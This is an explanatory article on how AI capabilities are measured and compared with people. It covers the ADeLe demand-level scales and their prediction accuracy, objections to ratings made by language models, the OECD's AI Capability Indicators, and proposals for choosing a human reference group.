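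| Items to predict | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on demand levels were no better at separating successes from failures than those of the trained language model. They did better on unfamiliar tasks, where ability-oriented evaluation is supposed to help. Their predicted success rates were also more realistic, differing from the actual rates on new benchmarks by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained language model.

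Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports "~88% accuracy" in predicting performance on new tasks. That figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not the percentage of predictions that were right. On new benchmarks, the AUROC fell to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study.

Good predictions do not show that there are 18 separate abilities. A predictor using only six of the ratings was almost as accurate on new benchmarks (0.74). One using only GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty, from 1 to 5, scored 0.73 on familiar tasks and 0.70 on new benchmarks. The full set of ratings is clearly better than this single rating, but only by about 0.05 on new benchmarks.

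The stronger argument for several scales is that they help explain results. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. Someone could use these scores to argue either that language models can reason or that they cannot. Many of the ratings for reasoning demands rise from level 3 to level 4 between the two halves, around the limit of this model's ability, so the method would predict a steep drop.

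### Objections to the method

The scales don't depend on other AI models, but their levels do depend on how many people could answer an item, and few people may be able to answer an item for reasons that do not affect a machine. Zhou and colleagues wanted people to be able to understand the scales, and they drew on research into animals and AI as well as human psychology. They left out working memory and processing speed, which they consider uninformative about AI. Their best evidence that the levels apply to AI is that models generally succeed less often as demands rise. This was true of 17 of the 18 scales when each was tested on items where its demand was the highest or tied for highest. The exception was spatial reasoning, which few of the benchmark items tested. Researchers have since begun to calibrate the scales on human data.

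The ability estimates also depend on which items are chosen. Leaving out items that demand more of another ability does not fully separate abilities that tend to occur together, such as abstraction and logical reasoning. The authors acknowledge that a collection with a different mix of items could give different curves.

Another concern is that a language model does the rating. The team repeated the work with DeepSeek-V3 and got similar agreement (0.83) and almost identical predictions. A much smaller Llama model gave worse agreement and worse predictions. Changing the order of the answer options made little difference to GPT-4o's ratings.

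GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, so its blind spots could affect both the ratings and the results. Zhou and colleagues checked whether its rating errors were related to its wrong answers and found an average correlation of −0.06, which they took as little or no association. But the correlations for individual scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, and the positive and negative values cancelled out in the average. With about 50 items per scale, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation stronger than 0.28 in either direction, yet five of the 18 were stronger. Testing only models other than the one that rated the items would avoid the problem.

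The 15 models are now old, and the best of them was close to the top of the scale. o1 answered 84% of the items correctly, and the collection has very few good items at level 5 or above. Some of the highest ability scores are above 5, so they depend on extending the fitted curve beyond the data. To make the curve fall, the team assumed that every model would fail at level 20.

Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics that would divide the items now at 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. Older models would fail nearly all of the new items, so their scores should barely change, and evaluators could compare older and newer models on the same scale. Harder questions alone won't be enough to measure today's AI agents, because every item in the collection is a text question with a single answer that a program can check.

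## How should AI be compared with people, and what has the OECD done?

The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, came to this problem through education policy. In its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project, it studies which human capabilities will be too difficult for AI and robots to reproduce over the next few decades, and what education most people would need to develop them. This requires comparing AI with people across almost everything people do at work.

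The OECD already ran a survey of adult skills, PIAAC, which tests literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. In 2017 Stuart Elliott, who leads the project, used PIAAC to assess AI. As Hernández-Orallo describes the method, subject experts judged whether AI could answer the survey's items. This takes little work, because nobody has to build or run a system, and the items come with human results. But each judgment covers only whether AI could answer that item, while an adult who answers it can usually do a good deal more. The ratings also depend on how well the experts know the latest systems.

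### What Hernández-Orallo advised

The project's first volume, published in 2021, collected advice from psychologists and AI researchers. Hernández-Orallo's chapter, which also gave the six reasons against using human tests directly, proposed starting from a list of 14 abilities that could apply to people, animals and machines.

Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold had drawn up the list two years earlier. They began with the factors that psychologists find in human test scores, the topics of research on animal cognition, the main areas of AI research, and two lists of what a general AI should be able to do. Then they merged the entries that meant much the same thing. They listed two abilities separately if a natural or artificial system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. They left out processing speed because they did not consider it an ability.

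Patrick Kyllonen's chapter in the same volume started from Carroll's classification of human abilities and the existing psychological tests of them. In that tradition, two skills belong to the same factor if people who are good at one are usually good at the other. Under Hernández-Orallo and Vold's rule, two skills are separate if a machine could conceivably have one without the other, however closely they go together in people. Kyllonen's approach is supported by almost a century of data. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's rule suits machines better, but it relies heavily on someone's judgement of what is conceivable.

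Few tests measure a single ability, so Hernández-Orallo recommended linking each test to several abilities and each ability to several tests. Describing a photograph, for example, takes both vision and language. Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had asked experts to fill in a table of such links for AI benchmarks. They also linked the same abilities to the tasks in different occupations, which let them relate benchmarks to jobs.

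However, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues could not use the table to add up performance. Hernández-Orallo notes that 90% on ImageNet (a test of recognising objects in photographs), 72% on a language test and 570 points in Pac-Man have no sensible average. The best results on different benchmarks also tend to come from different systems. The team instead counted research papers and news articles about each benchmark, so their results show where AI research is most active, not what AI can do.

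Converting each score to a human percentile would help compare AI with people, because a given lead over the average means more when people's scores vary less. Hernández-Orallo prefers percentiles to the human average, which AI researchers often treat as the threshold for "human-level performance". Suppose a system scores 72% on a test where people average 70%, and people's scores follow a normal distribution. The system beats about 98% of people if the standard deviation is 1 point, but only about 54% if it is 20 points.

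Hernández-Orallo considered percentiles a last resort because they depend on how much people vary on each test. He thought new tests should have a scale that does not depend on the population taking them. Until such tests existed, he suggested that experts could rate AI against written rubrics, much as Elliott's experts had done with PIAAC items.

One model for the new tests was the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition based on experiments with animals. Developers were given a simulated environment in which they could train their systems however they liked. The evaluators revealed the tasks only after training had ended, which makes it harder to build a system specifically for the test.

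Hernández-Orallo also wanted better records of how each result came about. The AI Collaboratory, a European Commission initiative, records who took a test, what the test was and how the evaluators ran it, for both people and AI systems. For GPT-4's bar exam result, the record would include the model, the exam and how the graders marked the essays. Hernández-Orallo and Anthony Cohn, another contributor to the 2021 volume, wrote again about how to describe tests in *A framework for characterising evaluation instruments of AI performance* (2023).

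### The OECD's Capability Indicators

The OECD released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, with nine scales of five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving web pages, and level 5 means reproducing every aspect of the human ability. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the technical chapters behind the scales and another 25 reviewed them.

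The OECD lists Hernández-Orallo, Kyllonen and Cohn among the developers, without assigning particular scales to them. The nine scales overlap considerably with the 14 abilities. This is a rough matching, based on their names and descriptions:

| OECD scale (2025) | Closest of the 14 abilities (2021) |
|---|---|
| Language | Comprehension and expression; communication |
| Social interaction | Mind modelling and social interaction; emotion and self-control |
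| Problem solving | Planning; quantitative and logical reasoning |
| Creativity | None |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | Metacognition and confidence assessment |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Memory; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction |
| Vision | Visual processing |
| Manipulation | Sensorimotor interaction |
| Robotic intelligence | Navigation |
| None | Auditory processing; attention and search |

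The OECD followed Hernández-Orallo's main recommendation to describe AI by its abilities rather than by the tasks it completes. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* argues that this is more practical because a modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of work tasks, most of which need several abilities at once, while the number of basic abilities is relatively small.

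The OECD did not adopt percentiles. Some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, an inconsistency it intends to address. The scales also depend on the systems they measure, because their levels are ordered by how difficult they are for AI. If a problem near the top proved easy for a new kind of system, the OECD would have to rearrange the scale.

The ratings also describe AI as a whole. Each rating is the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably, but any one system may lack parts of the ability. Hernández-Orallo raised this objection, among others, in 2021. It now matters less for language and reasoning than for robotics.

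The OECD relies on experts' judgement to fill large gaps in the evidence. Language and vision have had benchmarks for decades, while social interaction and creativity lack formal assessments. The middle levels of a scale often have standard tests, but experts gave estimates for the higher levels even without solid measurements. The OECD put the AI of November 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Its conclusion that AI had not reached level 4 therefore rests partly on the levels with the weakest evidence. The OECD now gives human assessments such as PIAAC a small part, occasionally using them to evaluate AI but valuing them mainly as inspiration for new tests.

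The ratings are two years old. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, followed by a monthly survey of experts and a workshop on missing tests. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which was open for comments in February 2026, still described the indicators as a beta version and listed updating them as one of the team's two priorities for the year.

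The other priority was linking the indicators to jobs. In May 2026 the OECD published a measure of how far AI's capabilities fall short of what each occupation requires. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative jobs had the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and sales. The OECD does not present the measure as a forecast of job losses, which would also depend on costs, regulation and employers' choices.

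Adding the gaps on the OECD's scales into a total has the same problem as averaging ImageNet and Pac-Man scores. Unless the OECD weights the scales, it treats one level on the language scale as equal to one level on the manipulation scale, and nobody has shown that they are equal.

### Compared with which people?

Two papers from 2026 each choose a single human reference group, and the two groups are very different. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing AI with adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They want a wide range of people, but they also want to know how AI systems will handle real work. That work involves knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and with formal education.

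Evaluators would write new tasks for ten mental faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. They would keep the tasks private so that developers could not train on them, and have an independent party check the tasks and the results. A large, demographically representative sample of these adults would then do the same tasks with the same instructions.

The result for each faculty is the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms, which is close to what Hernández-Orallo, who gave feedback on the paper, recommended in 2021. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, while a system below the median on any of them would probably struggle in some. So far this is a plan, which the paper illustrates with hypothetical systems.

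Percentiles also can't separate systems that outperform everyone in the sample, even if one is much better than another. This already matters for faculties in which the best models are ahead of nearly everyone.

Another difficulty is deciding which tools test takers may use. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. Burnell and colleagues would at least give people the same tools as the AI. Hernández-Orallo argued in 2021 that people should have their usual tools anyway, since almost nobody now writes without a spell checker or access to Wikipedia.

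Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use the whole world's population as the reference group. Hernández-Orallo and Luning Sun are among the co-authors. They start from the demand levels that a language model assigns with written rubrics, and try to tie each level to the share of people who could meet it:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the proportion of the world's population that would answer an item correctly, and L is the item's level. B, the base, is the factor by which the success rate falls with each level. Suppose 1% of people would get an item right. If B is 10, the item is at level 2, because 1% is one tenth of one tenth. If B is 5, its level is log(100)/log(5), or about 2.9.

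In the calibration itself, the team used a version of the formula that adds half a level when B is 10, which puts the 1% item at level 2.5. The extra half level does not affect their estimates of B, which depend only on how steeply difficulty rises between levels.

Nobody has given these items to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimated how the world's population would do. They took published results from five sources, including PISA and ICAR, and used language models to adjust them. In one PISA item, pupils get a formula relating a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace, and must calculate how fast he walks if his pace is 0.80 metres. In the PISA sample, 19% of the 15-year-olds answered correctly. The model receives the item, this percentage and a description of the pupils, then estimates what percentage of all people would succeed, allowing for age,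 schooling, forgetting and health.

To calibrate the levels, the team selected, for each ability, the items on which its demand was the highest or tied for highest. They averaged the estimated difficulty at each demand level and fitted a straight line. The original rubrics assume a base of about 10 for every ability, but the estimates ranged from 32 for the amount of work involved to 1.3 for spatial reasoning, with 5.1 for knowledge and 1.6 for comprehension. By these figures, one extra level of work cuts the success rate to a thirty-second of what it was, while five extra levels of comprehension cut it only to about a tenth. If the estimates are even roughly right, the same level on two scales can represent very different degrees of difficulty.

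The low bases may partly reflect the choice of items. School exams seldom include questions that only one person in 10,000 can answer, so success rates can't fall far as the rated demand rises, and the fitted line will be too flat. For social cognition, the line sloped the wrong way, which the team attributes to too few items at the higher levels.

### How well does the adjustment work?

To check the method, Romero and colleagues gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger people or pupils from one country, and asked them to predict the rate for everyone who took the test. They then compared both the prediction and the subgroup's unadjusted rate with the true rate. In the table, an error of 0.03 means three percentage points, and the ranges cover five language models. TIMSS is an international survey of mathematics and science in the fourth and eighth grades.

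| Test | Error, no adjustment | Error, adjusted by a model | Correlation, no adjustment | Correlation, adjusted by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| TIMSS | 0.13 | 0.12 to 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.53 to 0.71 |

The models reduced the error by roughly 40 to 55% on ICAR, but on TIMSS the adjustment made the correlation worse. An evaluator who wanted to know which TIMSS items were hardest overall would have done better to use one country's results without the language model.

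The TIMSS results also varied by country. The correlation was about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England, Australia and Ireland, but about 0.02 in another with Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues attribute the difference to cultural distance and unfamiliar curricula, and expect results to improve with better models. But a scale for the whole world needs to work in the second group of countries too.

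None of these checks covers the most important step, which is generalizing from a test's sample to the world's population. About three quarters of the nearly 97,000 people in the original ICAR sample were in the United States, and their average age was 26. When the models estimated the world's success rates on ICAR items, DeepSeek-v3.1's estimates differed from the sample's rates by an average of 17 percentage points, and Grok-3's by 34. There are no data to show which is closer to the world's true rates.

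Comparing AI with people on a scale defined by people's results also looks circular. Romero and colleagues reply that one could define a unit of length as the average human foot, then use it to measure individual people's feet and other objects. This answers the objection as far as the unit is concerned, because defining level 2 by the proportion of people who reach it does not determine whether a particular person or machine will reach it.

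But the comparison with feet assumes that somebody has measured the feet. Here, language models rate the items' demands and estimate how many people would succeed, and the finished scale is for testing language models. If the models misjudge what people find hard in the same way, that error becomes part of the unit. Testing a broad sample of people on some of the items would reveal the error.

Using the whole world's population as the reference group also makes "human level" easier to reach, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge, because it includes babies and people with cognitive decline. Suppose 40% of adults who finished secondary school can answer an item, but only 20% of all people can. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the item's level is 0.4 for the first group and 0.7 for the second. This shift is likely to be larger for algebra than for recognising that someone is angry, so an AI system's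 pattern of strengths could depend on the reference group. If the shift were 0.3 for every item, changing the group would only move the scale's zero point, as switching from Celsius to Kelvin does.

Evaluators could use both groups. Romero and colleagues intend to use the world's population only to set the units of the scales. Any group of people can then have its own profile on those scales. Adults who finished secondary school could be one such group, if someone tests them as Burnell and colleagues propose.
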